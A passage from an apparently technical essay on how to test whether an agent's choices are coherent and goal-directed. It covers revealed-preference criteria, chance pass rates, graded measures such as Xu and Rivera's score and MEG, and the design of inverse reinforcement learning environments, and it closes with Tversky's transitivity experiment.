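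In a tree, any two menus are either nested or have no outcomes in common. Nested menus can't reveal inconsistent preferences in a tree or with budgets, but the reasons differ. A shopper who spends all her money in the larger budget buys something she couldn't afford in the smaller one. An agent in a tree can choose an outcome from the larger menu that is also in the smaller one, but to reach it the agent must pass through the state with the smaller menu and make the same choice there.

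Menus can also conflict without sharing any outcomes if the observer knows that some outcomes are better than others. Suppose a robot's outcome includes both the dock it reaches and the battery charge it has left, and more charge is always better at the same dock. From the west room, it chooses X with 3 units left over Y with 4. From the east room, it chooses Y with 3 units left over X with 4. The rooms have no outcomes in common, but the choices would require

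u(X, 3) ≥ u(Y, 4) > u(Y, 3) ≥ u(X, 4) > u(X, 3).

This is impossible even if the robot can be indifferent, because it must strictly prefer each dock with 4 units to the same dock with 3. The observer still needs a reason to believe that the robot values battery charge.

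## Do graded measures of coherence escape the problem?

All the criteria so far are pass/fail. In a tree environment, where every policy passes, a graded measure might still distinguish between policies. For example, it might score a policy that fits many goals higher than one that fits only a few unusual goals.

### Random rewards against random policies

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a measure of this kind. Their mentor on the project was Richard Ngo, who had earlier argued for replacing formal coherence with goal-directedness. They compare two ways of producing a policy. One is to pick a policy at random, with every policy equally likely. The other is to draw a random reward function and then pick a policy that is optimal for it. A policy's score is

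G(π) = (probability of getting π by drawing a reward) / (probability of getting π by drawing a policy).

Suppose we draw the utilities of docks X and Y in the two-room building independently from the same continuous range. X is better half the time, and the optimal robot then goes to X from both rooms. This policy has probability ½ when we draw utilities and ¼ when we draw policies, so it scores 2, as does the policy of always going to Y. The two robots that reverse themselves are optimal only if the utilities are exactly equal, which has probability zero, so they score 0.

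If we draw utilities for final states in this way, a policy has a positive score exactly when it meets the strict criterion. If a policy meets the criterion for one utility function, it also meets it for all sufficiently similar ones, so we have some chance of drawing one of them. A policy that fails the criterion can be optimal only when there are ties.

The average score over all policies is always 1, because the probabilities of getting each policy by drawing a reward add up to 1. The policies that pass the strict criterion therefore have an average score of 1 divided by the chance pass rate. In the building with ten rooms, 2 of the 1,024 policies pass, and each scores 512. If every policy passes, the average is 1. The measure has an advantage over a simple pass mark because it can't give every policy a high score.

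Xu and Rivera also draw rewards for individual transitions between states. Every policy then has some chance of being optimal, since we might draw a reward function close to the one that rewards the agent for following that policy. But some policies have a much better chance than others.

The environment with two states, where the agent can stay or swap in each, is an example. Suppose each of the four transitions has a random reward between 0 and 1, and the discount factor is very close to 1. The agent then wants the highest average reward per step, which it gets by staying in state 1, staying in state 2, or swapping forever. Swapping forever is best if the average of the two swapping rewards, m, is higher than both rewards for staying. For a given m, the probability that both staying rewards are below m is m². The average of m² is 7/24, so always swapping is optimal with probability 7/24.

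| Policy | Probability of being optimal | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Go to state 1 and stay there | 17/48 | 1.42 |
| Go to state 2 and stay there | 17/48 | 1.42 |
| Always swap | 7/24 | 1.17 |
| Always stay put | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |

Always staying put is optimal only if the two rewards for staying are almost equal, since otherwise the agent should move to the better state. When reward depended only on the state, always swapping also required almost equal rewards. Here it scores above average, because the agent can be rewarded for the move itself.

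### Estimating the score with a classifier

An environment with ten states and four actions has 4¹⁰ policies, or about a million. Most would never appear in a reasonable number of random draws, so we can't estimate their scores by counting. Xu and Rivera instead train a classifier to estimate which of the two methods produced a policy.

Suppose we toss a fair coin to decide whether to draw a reward or a policy. Write p for the probability of getting a particular policy by drawing a reward, q for its probability when we draw a policy, and c for the probability that it came from a reward. Because both methods are equally likely, Bayes' theorem gives

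c = ½p / (½p + ½q) = p / (p + q).

Multiplying both sides by p + q gives cp + cq = p, so cq = p(1 − c), and therefore

G(π) = p/q = c / (1 − c).

If the classifier gives an 80 per cent probability that a policy came from a reward, the policy's estimated score is 0.8/0.2 = 4. If it gives 50 per cent, the score is 1.

Xu and Rivera tested the method on 10,000 random environments with ten states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.9. In each state, a given action always led to the same next state, and at least one action left the agent where it was. They computed an optimal policy for half the environments and chose a random policy for the other half. In this test they made rewards *sparse* by drawing them for a random number of transitions and leaving the rest at zero. They reasoned that an agent has to look further ahead when rewards are rare.

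They gave the classifier several descriptions of each policy. The most useful was whether the policy stays in a state forever, which they call a *self-loop*. The second was the number of states directly reachable from those the policy visits, and the third was how long the policy takes to start repeating itself. Combining the descriptions improved accuracy by only about 1 to 4 percentage points. A policy was less likely to have come from a reward if it had more self-loops, and more likely if it visited better-connected states. The two-state example suggests why self-loops matter. An optimal agent usually travels to the best place to stay, while a random policy gets stuck in several places that needn't be equally good.

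The classifier worked less well when the environments had less structure. In environments with random transition probabilities, Xu and Rivera drew 10,000 reward functions and found that no policy was optimal more than three times. They conclude that the optimal policies were spread roughly evenly over all policies. If those environments also had about a million policies, this is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the 10,000 draws would produce different optimal policies even if only a tenth of all policies were ever optimal.

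Xu and Rivera also tried the method on a simulated taxi that collects and delivers a passenger. They trained policies to do this task, then altered them by giving each action that left the taxi in place a 50 per cent chance of being replaced with one that moved it. The classifier rated the altered policies as more likely than the originals to have come from a random reward. This surprised Xu and Rivera, who call the tests inconclusive. Random changes to a trained policy are unlikely to make its choices fit together better, so the classifier may have mainly learned to detect policies that keep moving.

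In another test, they trained versions of the language model LLaMA-2-7B to predict either every token in a text or only a few randomly chosen ones. A classifier could tell the versions apart from their internal activity, even on a different set of maths problems. This shows that the two kinds of training affect internal activity differently, but not that either model is more coherent.

### What the score measures in a tree

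Consider a *symmetric* tree, in which all the branches at any fork have the same shape. The hall with a left room leading to A or B and a right room leading to C or D is an example. Draw the utilities of the final states independently from the same continuous distribution. **Every policy then scores exactly 1.**

To prove this, we can turn any policy into any other by swapping branches of the tree. A swap moves the utilities to different final states, but every arrangement of independent draws from the same distribution is equally likely, so all policies are equally likely to be optimal. In the example, each of the eight policies has a probability of ⅛ under both methods. The proof still works if we draw rewards for every state along the way, or only for a few states chosen at random, provided we break ties at random.

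If the tree isn't symmetric, the scores differ. Suppose the agent can go left to A or go right to a room with doors to B and C. It has four policies, because a policy specifies which door to take in the right-hand room even if the agent goes left. With random utilities, each final state has a one-third chance of being the best.

- Going left is optimal with probability ⅓. B and C are equally likely to be the better option in the right-hand room, so each of the two policies that go left has a probability of ⅙. Each scores 4 × ⅙ = ⅔.
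- Going right is optimal with probability ⅔. Each of the two policies that go right has a probability of ⅓ and scores 4 × ⅓ = 4/3.

All four policies meet the strict criterion, and none is more consistent than the others. The policies that go right score higher only because they lead to a room with more options. If there were nine final states on the right instead of two, the policies that go left would score 0.2 and those that go right would score 1.8.

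*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a general result of this kind. In environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. When an agent maximises its average reward over time, most reward functions also favour heading for larger sets of final states. The theorem supports a prediction about an agent that we already know is optimising an unknown reward, but not the reverse inference that an agent with few options is less coherent. In the example, a robot that goes left because its parcel belongs at A gets the low score even though it has chosen correctly.

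A policy can also get the same score for different reasons:

| Environment | Policies that meet the strict criterion | Their scores |
|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, both leading to X or Y | 2 of 4 | 2 |
| Hall with rooms leading to A or B and to C or D | 8 of 8 | 1 |
| Hall with rooms leading to X or Y and to X or Z | 6 of 8 | 4/3 |
| A on the left; B or C on the right | 4 of 4 | ⅔ or 4/3 |

A policy scores 4/3 in the third environment because it avoided the contradictions that two of the eight policies contain, and in the last environment because it went to the larger room. The score alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so it helps to report the chance pass rate alongside it.

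The result also depends on the rewards we consider likely. If we were certain that only A had any value, the two policies that go left would score 2 and the others would score 0. The discount factor matters too. Turner and colleagues point out that if the rewards of all states come from the same distribution, an agent who cares only about its next reward is equally likely to go either way. If we draw rewards for the right-hand room and the final states from the same distribution, all four policies in the last example approach a score of 1 as the discount factor approaches zero.

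### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. Its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), compares predictions based on a goal with predictions based on chance.

An agent can pursue a goal without being perfect at it, so they consider every level of competence. For each expected utility the agent could achieve, they find the most random policy that achieves it. This assumes nothing about the agent beyond its goal and how well it achieves it. In an ordinary Markov decision process, these policies are the soft-optimal policies described earlier, with a *rationality parameter* β that sets how strongly the agent favours better options. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random,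 and as β increases it makes fewer mistakes.

MEG is the average improvement in prediction from the best of these policies:

MEG = highest value, over all β, of the average of Σ [log π_β(a | s) − log(1/k)].

The sum covers the agent's decisions in a run. π_β(a | s) is the probability that the model policy gives to the action the agent took, and k is the number of actions available to the agent. We average over runs of the agent's own policy.

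Suppose a mouse in the middle of a corridor sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability. It moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. At β = log 2, the model policy also moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Using natural logarithms, its average log-probability for the mouse's actual moves is

0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50.

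Random guessing gives log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the same utility function predicts its behaviour perfectly with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that we could give such behaviour a negative score instead.

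Multiplying the utility function by a constant doesn't change the score, because the best β changes to compensate. But the maximum score rises with the number of decisions and options, so a higher score in a larger environment may only mean that there was more behaviour to predict.

If we don't know the agent's goal, we can choose *target variables* and take the highest MEG for any utility function over them. If the dock is the target in the two-room building and runs are equally likely to start in either room, the robot that always goes to X scores 0.69. The robot that goes to X from the west room and to Y from the east scores 0, because no preference between the docks predicts its choices better than chance. But if 90 per cent of runs start in the west room, the second robot scores 0.37, because a preference for X predicts most of its choices. If every run starts there, it scores 0.69.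 MEG describes behaviour in the situations the agent meets, so it can miss a contradiction in a room the agent rarely enters.

### A cliff and a wider goal

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it up one extra square. It gets 10 points in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

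One experiment measured the MEG of an optimal policy modified to act at random between 10 and 90 per cent of the time. MEG fell towards zero as the policy became more random, both for the environment's own reward and for the best-fitting utility function found with a small neural network.

The other experiment made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four. The optimal policy's MEG for the true reward fell as the goal grew. More policies do well when the goal is large, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming for it. A high chance pass rate weakens evidence in a similar way.

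But when the neural network learned the utility function, MEG stayed high. The optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its behaviour well. An agent is also less likely to achieve this narrower goal by chance. The narrow goal fits the agent's behaviour better than the broad one its designers gave it, so a high score doesn't show that we have found the right goal.

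### Scoring an agent on its own actions

MEG also depends heavily on the choice of target. A mouse that always goes left gets the cheese half the time, so it scores 0 if the target is the cheese. If the target is its own movement, it scores 0.69, because a preference for going left predicts every move. MacDermott and colleagues give as a general limitation that any deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions if the set of utility functions is flexible enough. They therefore think scoring a language model on the text it produces would tell us little.

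In a tree, using final states as the target is no stricter. The departure count makes any deterministic policy uniquely optimal, so the policy gets the maximum score.

For a model that samples its tokens, the logarithms of its sequence probabilities serve as a utility function that predicts its behaviour as well as possible. Its MEG is then the entropy of uniformly random text minus the entropy of its own text, so the score measures only how predictable the text is. The two-token model discussed earlier, which writes *aa* with probability 0.63, has an entropy of 1.05. Uniformly random text of that length has an entropy of 1.39, so the model scores 0.34. If we changed its settings so that it always wrote the same two letters, it would score 1.39, whichever letters they were.

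MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving the agent's actions out of the target. They also prove that if the agent's decisions affect a later variable only through an earlier one, the agent's score for the earlier variable is at least as high as its score for the later one. For example, if an agent can affect the state of the world next week only by affecting its state tomorrow, the agent must appear at least as goal-directed about tomorrow's state as about next week's. The converse doesn't hold, so choosing a later target can make the test stricter.

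### Charging for complicated goals

Another way to deal with invented goals is to penalise complexity. Laurent Orseau and colleagues (2018) estimate the probability that a system is an "agent" rather than a "device". Xu and Rivera explain that this method resembles their own comparison of rewards and policies, except that it can give simpler goals more weight.

Vanessa Kosoy's 2023 definition makes the penalty explicit. For each goal, it takes the length of the shortest program for any policy that does at least as well as the agent at that goal, then subtracts roughly the length of the shortest description of the goal. The agent's score is the largest difference over all goals. A chess program might score highly, because we can state the rules of chess much more briefly than we can describe how to play well. A goal that only rewards an agent for following its policy has to contain a description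 of that policy, so the difference is about zero.

This score could distinguish between policies even in a large tree. But in a tree with only a few choices, every policy has a short description, so no policy can score high. We also can't calculate the score in practice, because that would require searching through every possible goal and program. Finally, the description lengths depend on the language we use. An observer who chose a language after seeing the policy could give almost any goal a short name.

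### Newer measures

Measures that specify the task in advance don't need to search for a goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance with what it could achieve by using its abilities fully. A score of 0 means the agent does no better than chance, and 1 means it does as well as its abilities allow. Suppose random choices would earn 20 points on a block-building task, the agent's measured abilities would allow it to earn 60, and it earns 50. That is 30 of the 40 points available above chance, so it scores 0.75. The measure separates lack of skill from lack of effort, and it works in a tree because the observer can't change the goal afterwards. But an agent that coherently pursues some other goal will get a low score.

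Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combine observations of behaviour with measurements of a model's internal activity. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a relatively small OpenAI model, to find its way through text versions of grid mazes. It made more mistakes in larger and more crowded mazes, but they found no significant difference when they rotated or reflected a maze or swapped its start and goal.

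When the maze contained a key but no door to unlock, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards it. These detours are mistakes if only reaching the goal square matters. An observer who could choose the utility function afterwards might instead choose one that assigns value to picking up keys.

Arghal and colleagues also trained *probes*, programs meant to read the model's beliefs from its internal activity. The probes revealed a rough map that included the model's approximate position and the goal's location, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. This could help with cases like the robot that can't tell the west room from the east. If an agent takes a wrong turn that would be right according to its internal map, it may have a mistaken belief rather than an inconsistent goal.

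*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because any score only describes how well a formal model fits a system. The mouse that always goes left supports part of this argument, since its score is 0 or 0.69 depending on the target. Observers can disagree about which target matters, but once they fix the target and the range of situations, the score doesn't depend on who calculates it.

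### What an optimal policy reveals about its environment

In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate how much we learn about an environment from knowing that a policy is optimal in it. The environment has n states and m actions. We know the reward for each state, and at least two states have different rewards, but we don't know where the actions lead. Every possible set of transition probabilities is equally likely. They prove that learning which deterministic policy is optimal gives us exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. With ten states and four actions, this is 20 bits.

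The proof groups the possible environments by which policy is optimal in them. For any two policies, we can swap the results of their chosen actions in every state where they choose differently. The second policy then behaves in the new environment exactly as the first did in the old one. This swap pairs each environment where the first policy is optimal with one where the second is, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of environments. Ties occur in a zero share of environments. Since there are mⁿ policies, learning which is optimal narrows the possible environments to 1/mⁿ of what they were, which provides log mⁿ = n log m bits of information.

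The result holds for discounted rewards, for average rewards and, under mild conditions, for rewards over a fixed number of steps. It covers only exactly optimal policies that don't choose at random and have no memory, in environments where the agent can observe the full state.

A coherence test works the other way round. The observer knows the environment and wants to find out whether the policy is optimal for any suitable goal. The 20 bits don't help, because a policy chosen by rolling dice also takes 20 bits to specify and tells us nothing about the environment. The proof even implies that an observer who didn't know where the actions led would have to give every policy a score of 1 on Xu and Rivera's measure, because each policy would be equally likely to be optimal, as in a symmetric tree.

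Harwood and colleagues allow rewards only for states and leave rewards for actions to future work. Their result can't hold for all action rewards, because a reward for following a particular policy makes that policy optimal wherever the actions lead. Learning that the policy is optimal then gives us no information about the environment.

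## How should an environment be designed so that a coherence test is informative?

An observer planning a coherence test can often choose the environment, and can calculate the chance pass rate before watching the agent. A good design makes that rate low but still lets agents with consistent goals pass.

### What the environment needs

The observer should describe the outcomes before seeing any choices, because anyone who describes them afterwards can split them into finer outcomes until the agent passes. The agent must also be able to tell its starting states apart. Otherwise it may choose badly in one of them even though its goal is consistent.

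For a coherence test to be informative, the agent must be able to reach the same outcomes from several states, along routes that stay separate. The most direct way is to offer the same two outcomes in two different rooms, so that the agent could choose one outcome in the first room and the other in the second.

The observer then has to see what the agent does from each of those states, because a single run always fits some goal. The observer can reset a robot or a program after each run by erasing its memory and starting it somewhere else. Without the reset, a robot that took the last parcel to dock X might go to Y next time because it expects X to be full. Nobody can reset a person, so experimenters look for other ways to keep one choice from affecting the next. *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) describes a 1997 experiment in which subjects couldn't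 stock up, because they had to consume everything they chose by the end of the experiment.

Nothing on the way to an outcome should matter to the agent. If the robot likes warm corridors, it may pick a dock because the corridor leading to it is warm. An observer who can't remove such rewards can at least make the corridors equally warm.

The observer also needs a rule for ties. *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* notes that a strict revealed preference rules out indifference, and cites a 2019 method by Bouacida that can reveal it. A simple check is to make one outcome slightly better. If a robot goes to X from one room and to Y from another because it is indifferent between them, adding a small bonus to X should make it go to X from both rooms. If it still goes to Y from the second room, indifference doesn't explain its choices, though a preferential gap might.

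Finally, the observer should have the robot repeat each choice from the same state. If the robot sometimes goes to X and sometimes to Y from the same room, its choices are noisy or it is indifferent. If it always goes to X from one room and always to Y from another, noise is a poor explanation for the difference.

### Three docks and six rooms

Suppose there are three docks, A, B and C, and each room has doors to two of them. With one room for each pair, 6 of the 8 policies pass both criteria, and the two circular ones fail.

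Adding a second room for each pair makes 64 policies possible. A policy passes the strict criterion if the robot chooses the same dock in both rooms for each pair and its three preferences don't form a cycle. One policy fits each of the six rankings of the docks, so 6 of the 64 pass.

The weak criterion also passes policies that require a tie between two docks, as long as the third dock is better or worse than both. There are three ways to pick the tied pair, two ways to split the choices between that pair's two rooms, and two positions for the third dock (first or last). This adds 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 policies, for a total of 18 that pass. Every other policy requires a tie among all three docks.

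To see how much a pass tells us, compare a coherent robot with one that picks every door at random. By Bayes' theorem, a pass multiplies the odds that the robot is coherent by

(probability that a coherent robot passes) / (probability that a random robot passes).

If a coherent robot always passes, this is 1 divided by the chance pass rate.

| Rooms for each pair | Policies | Pass the strict criterion | Pass the weak criterion | Odds multiplied by (strict) | Odds multiplied by (weak) |
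|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 64 | 6 | 18 | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 512 | 6 | 42 | 85 | 12 |

Suppose we initially think there is a 20 per cent chance that the robot is coherent. If it passes the strict criterion with six rooms, the chance rises to 73 per cent. In a tree, every policy passes, so a pass leaves the chance at 20 per cent.

A coherent robot can fail the test if it makes mistakes. Suppose it ranks the docks A, B, C but takes the wrong door 5 per cent of the time. It passes the strict criterion in six rooms only 74 per cent of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds that a robot is coherent by 7.9 instead of 10.7. A fail multiplies them by 0.29, which is weaker evidence against coherence than if the robot never made mistakes. If we run the robot five times from each room and use its most common choice, it passes more than 99 per cent of the time, provided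 its mistakes are independent.

Repetition also distinguishes robots that fail because they choose at random from those that fail because their fixed policy is contradictory. A robot with a fixed policy makes the same choice every time in a given room, while one that tosses a coin on every run has only a 1 in 16 chance of making the same choice five times.

### Power and predictive success

Following Bronars (1987), economists define a test's *power* as the share of random choosers who would fail it, or 1 minus the chance pass rate. Under the strict criterion, the three-room design has a power of 25 per cent and the six-room design has a power of 91 per cent.

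Power describes the test alone. To judge how well a theory fits a group of people, we also need to know how many of them passed. Selten (1989), in *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success*, examines a measure that he had developed with Krischker in 1983:

m = r − a.

Here r is the *hit rate*, the share of observations that fit the theory, and a is the *area*, the share of all possible outcomes that fit it. In a tree both are 1, so m is 0. Beatty and Crawford applied this measure to a large panel of Spanish households and concluded that it can radically change the assessment of how well economic theory performs.

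Selten compares the difference, r − a, with two alternatives, r/a and (r − a)/(1 − a). Two experiments analysed by Andreoni and colleagues show that the choice of measure can matter. Both used the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) as the test. In one, people divided money between themselves and a partner. In the other, they chose between gambles with larger prizes and gambles with better chances of winning.

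| | Sharing money | Choosing gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects who passed (r) | 91% | 56% |
| Random choosers who would pass (a) | 25% | 9% |
| r − a | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| r/a | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| (r − a)/(1 − a) | 0.88 | 0.52 |

The theory scores higher in the sharing experiment on two of the measures, but higher in the gambling experiment on the ratio. Selten proves that r − a is the only measure that satisfies a set of plausible axioms, apart from changes of scale that preserve the order of the scores. The difference has the advantage of giving a low score to a theory that is precise but usually wrong. If a theory allows one pattern in a thousand and 2 per cent of people follow it, the ratio is 20 but the difference is only 0.019.

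For a single agent, though, the ratio is more useful. If coherent agents always pass, a pass multiplies the odds that the agent is coherent by 1/a.

### Random compared with what?

All these figures are based on the assumption that an agent that isn't coherent chooses uniformly at random. Andreoni and colleagues accept that this assumption is simple and natural, but object that it ignores what people actually choose. Suppose two budgets cross at a point where a shopper would have to spend half her money on cigarettes. Shoppers choosing at random would often contradict themselves near that point, but real shoppers who don't smoke would never choose anything near it, so the test would probably miss any inconsistency in their choices.

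Bronars's two other methods make the random choices less extreme. The first draws random budget shares that are equal across the goods on average, and the second centres them on what people bought. In the sharing experiment, power falls from 75 per cent to 59 per cent with the first method and to 44 per cent with the second.

Another approach is to build imaginary subjects from real choices. For each budget, Andreoni and colleagues pool everyone's choices and draw one at random. In an example with two people and two crossing budgets, the imaginary subjects violate GARP a quarter of the time if the people chose near the crossing, and never if they chose far from it. Bronars's original method gives a violation rate of about 12 per cent in both cases.

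When tastes differ, this approach may combine a selfish person's choice from one budget with a generous person's choice from another, and the result looks inconsistent although both people were consistent. Andreoni and colleagues therefore also try drawing mostly from people who made similar choices elsewhere. In the sharing experiment, the imaginary subjects' violation rate then ranges from 15 to 73 per cent, depending on how similar the people have to be. No setting is clearly best, so the power of an experiment always depends on a guess about what an inconsistent person would do.

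Hjertstrand (2019), in *Power Against Random Expenditure Allocation for Revealed Preference Tests*, instead assumes that a consumer allocates only a fraction of her spending at random, and examines how power changes with that fraction. Boccardi criticises Beatty and Crawford's measure for ignoring how the observed choices affect the chance of detecting a violation, and proposes one that combines fit and power. A later paper by Boccardi extends this measure to menus that aren't budgets, such as the robot's rooms.

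The same difficulty arises in the building with six rooms. Suppose all robots of a certain model avoid dock C 95 per cent of the time because it is hard to reach, but choose between A and B with equal probability. Such a robot passes the strict criterion 41 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for a uniformly random one. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that a robot is coherent, rather than one of this model, by only 2.4. The observer would do better to replace C with a dock that the robots find about as attractive as the others.

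It also helps to consider rules that a robot might follow without having any goal. For example, a robot that always takes the left-hand door passes if the two rooms for each pair of docks have the same layout and its choices happen to fit a ranking. If the second room swaps the doors, the robot goes to a different dock from each room for every pair, so it fails both criteria.

Andreoni and colleagues also measure how close a person who passed came to failing. Their *Afriat Power Index* is the smallest factor by which we would have to enlarge the budgets for the choices to violate GARP. For the shopper whose two $12 budgets cross, apples cost $1 and bread $2 in week A, and the prices are reversed in week B. She buys 8 apples and 2 loaves in week A, then 2 apples and 8 loaves in week B. Each basket would have cost $18 in the other week, so the index is 18/12 = 1.5, and she was not close to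 violating GARP. If she instead buys 4.4 apples and 3.8 loaves, then 3.8 apples and 4.4 loaves, each basket would have cost $12.60 in the other week, and the index is 1.05.

They suggest 1.05 as a reasonable limit for a demanding test, because economists often use a matching 5 per cent tolerance for small violations. By that standard, 83 per cent of the people who passed in the sharing experiment had faced a demanding test. But one pair of budgets that cross near a person's choices is enough to produce a good score, even if the others are useless.

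### A region without rewards

Real environments rarely consist of separate rooms with two doors. In a discussion of Xu and Rivera's measure, Richard Ngo suggested a way to test part of a larger environment. The observer draws a boundary around a region where the agent receives no reward, so that only leaving the region can be worth anything. Each exit then acts as a final state, and the observer asks:

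1. Does the agent always take the shortest path to the exit it uses?
2. For any two exits it uses, is there a number k such that it always goes to one of them unless the other is at least k steps closer?
3. Do these comparisons give a ranking of all the exits?

An agent that uses many exits isn't necessarily incoherent, since several may be almost equally good. Ngo would also tolerate a few contradictions.

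A coherence test can be hard to pass by chance even when a robot has only two possible exits. In a corridor of six squares with an exit at each end, a robot that steps left or right on each square has 64 possible policies. If it steps right on one square and left on the square to its right, it gets stuck between them. The policies that always reach an exit therefore go left up to some square and right after it. There are 7 of these, including the two that always go the same way. Only these 7 pass, so the chance pass rate is 11 per cent.

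The first question makes sense only if the agent prefers to arrive sooner. With a discount factor γ, an exit worth v that is d steps away has a present value of γᵈv. The agent prefers X to Y when

d(X) − d(Y) < log[v(X)/v(Y)] / log(1/γ).

The right-hand side is the number of extra steps that X is worth, and k is this number rounded up. An agent that doesn't discount has no reason to hurry, so a detour wouldn't be evidence that it is incoherent.

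The formula also shows that choices can rank the exits consistently and still be incoherent. The extra steps X is worth over Z must equal the extra steps X is worth over Y plus the extra steps Y is worth over Z. Suppose an agent will take three extra steps to reach X rather than Y, and three to reach Y rather than Z, but refuses to take five to reach X rather than Z. Its choices rank the exits X, Y, Z, in that order, but no combination of exit values and a constant discount factor can explain them.

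Agents that never leave the region are also a problem. In the corridor, a robot that steps right on the first square and left on the last can never get out, whatever it does on the squares in between. There are 16 such policies. An observer who asks Ngo's questions will find nothing wrong with them because the robot uses no exits, and all 16 are optimal if both exits are worse than staying inside. The observer needs an independent reason to think the agent would rather leave.

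### Recovering a goal and testing for one

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning also design environments, but they start by assuming that the behaviour is close to optimal, which a coherence test can't do. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for example, states that the behaviour "is assumed to be approximately optimal".

Amin and Singh distinguish two reasons why an observer may be unable to identify an agent's reward from its behaviour. *Representational unidentifiability* remains in every environment, because a constant reward is consistent with any behaviour and no behaviour determines a reward's scale or zero point. *Experimental unidentifiability* arises when two rewards would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in any the observer has tried.

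In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y that lies on some of those paths. A second maze shows that y is rewarding. A third shows that the agent goes to y instead if x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4.

If the observer can choose any rules of movement, Amin and Singh's algorithm recovers the reward of every state in two stages. It starts with a knockout tournament, in which the observer pairs up the states and lets the agent stay in one state of each pair or move to the other. The preferred states go through to the next round. With 100 states, finding the best state takes 7 rounds, and a similar tournament finds the worst.

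The second stage measures the value of every other state. In each of them, the agent can stay or take a gamble between the best and the worst state. The observer first offers a 50 per cent chance of the best. If the agent takes the gamble, the state is worth at most the midpoint between the best and the worst, so the observer next offers a 25 per cent chance. If it stays, the observer offers 75 per cent. Each environment can test all the states at once, and it halves the interval in which each value can lie. Seven more environments are enough to fix every reward to within 1 per cent of the range between the best and the worst, for a total of about 21. In general, the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error.

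This efficiency makes the method useless for testing whether the agent has a goal. The algorithm finds the best state through a tournament, reading one choice from each pair. These comparisons form a tree, so they can't contradict each other. In the second stage, every gamble falls inside the range that earlier answers left open, so either reply is consistent with them. The algorithm would therefore assign a complete and precise list of rewards even to an agent that chose at random. Amin and Singh accept this by defining success so that the algorithm may output anything if the agent's true reward is constant, since such an agent may behave arbitrarily.

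An observer who wants to test for a goal has to ask questions whose answers would already be known if the agent had one. Each pair in the tournament provides one such question. If the agent stays in the first state when it could move to the second, it should also leave the second for the first, unless it is indifferent. The second stage needs an extra environment to provide such a question. Once the answers place a state between 50 and 75 per cent of the range, the observer can offer a gamble with only a 30 per cent chance of the best state, which an agent with a consistent reward will turn down. This wouldn't help someone trying to recover the reward, but an agent without a consistent reward could fail the test.

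The same conflict appears when the observer can choose only from a limited set of environments. Amin and Singh recommend picking, at each step, the environment guaranteed to rule out the most rewards that still fit the agent's behavior. If some strategy can guarantee a certain reduction with n environments, this method comes within ε of it after at most n ln(V/ε) environments, where V is the initial volume of possible rewards. They tested it on a grid of 100 squares where the observer could only build walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had 1, and the rest had none. The best method that used a single maze still got at least one square wrong by more than 5 on average, so several mazes were necessary. However, the guarantee covers only the answers that a consistent agent could give.

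*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses several tasks to learn rewards that carry over to new ones, and *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers what an observer can learn from several experts. Pooling experts makes a coherence test harder to interpret, because two experts whose choices conflict may want different things.

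*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a method from He and Dragan (2021) that comes closer to a test. A person gives a learner a rough version of the reward, and the learner looks for an unusual environment in which that reward would fail, so that the person can revise it. A coherence test requires a similar search for an environment in which the agent's next choice could contradict its earlier ones.

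## What have coherence tests of people and language models shown?

In 1969 Amos Tversky tried to design choices that would make people contradict themselves. He offered them five gambles in which the chance of winning rose slightly as the prize fell. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), who repeated the experiment in *Transitivity of Preferences*, converted the prizes to 2007 dollars:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
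|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $28.00 |
| b | 8/24 | $26.60 |
| c | 9/24 | $25.20 |
| d | 10/24 | $23.80 |
| e | 11/24 | $22.40 |

Neighbouring gambles differ in their chance of winning by only 1/24. Someone who ignores this difference will choose the gamble with the larger prize: a over b, b over c, c over d, and d over e. But a and e differ by 4/24, so the same person may choose e over a for its better chance of winning.

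Tversky asked each participant about all ten pairs of five options 20 times, with other questions in between so that people wouldn't remember their earlier answers. The pairs overlapped enough to make the test demanding. Someone who answered each pair once by tossing a coin would have only a 120 in 1,024 chance of giving answers that fit a ranking.

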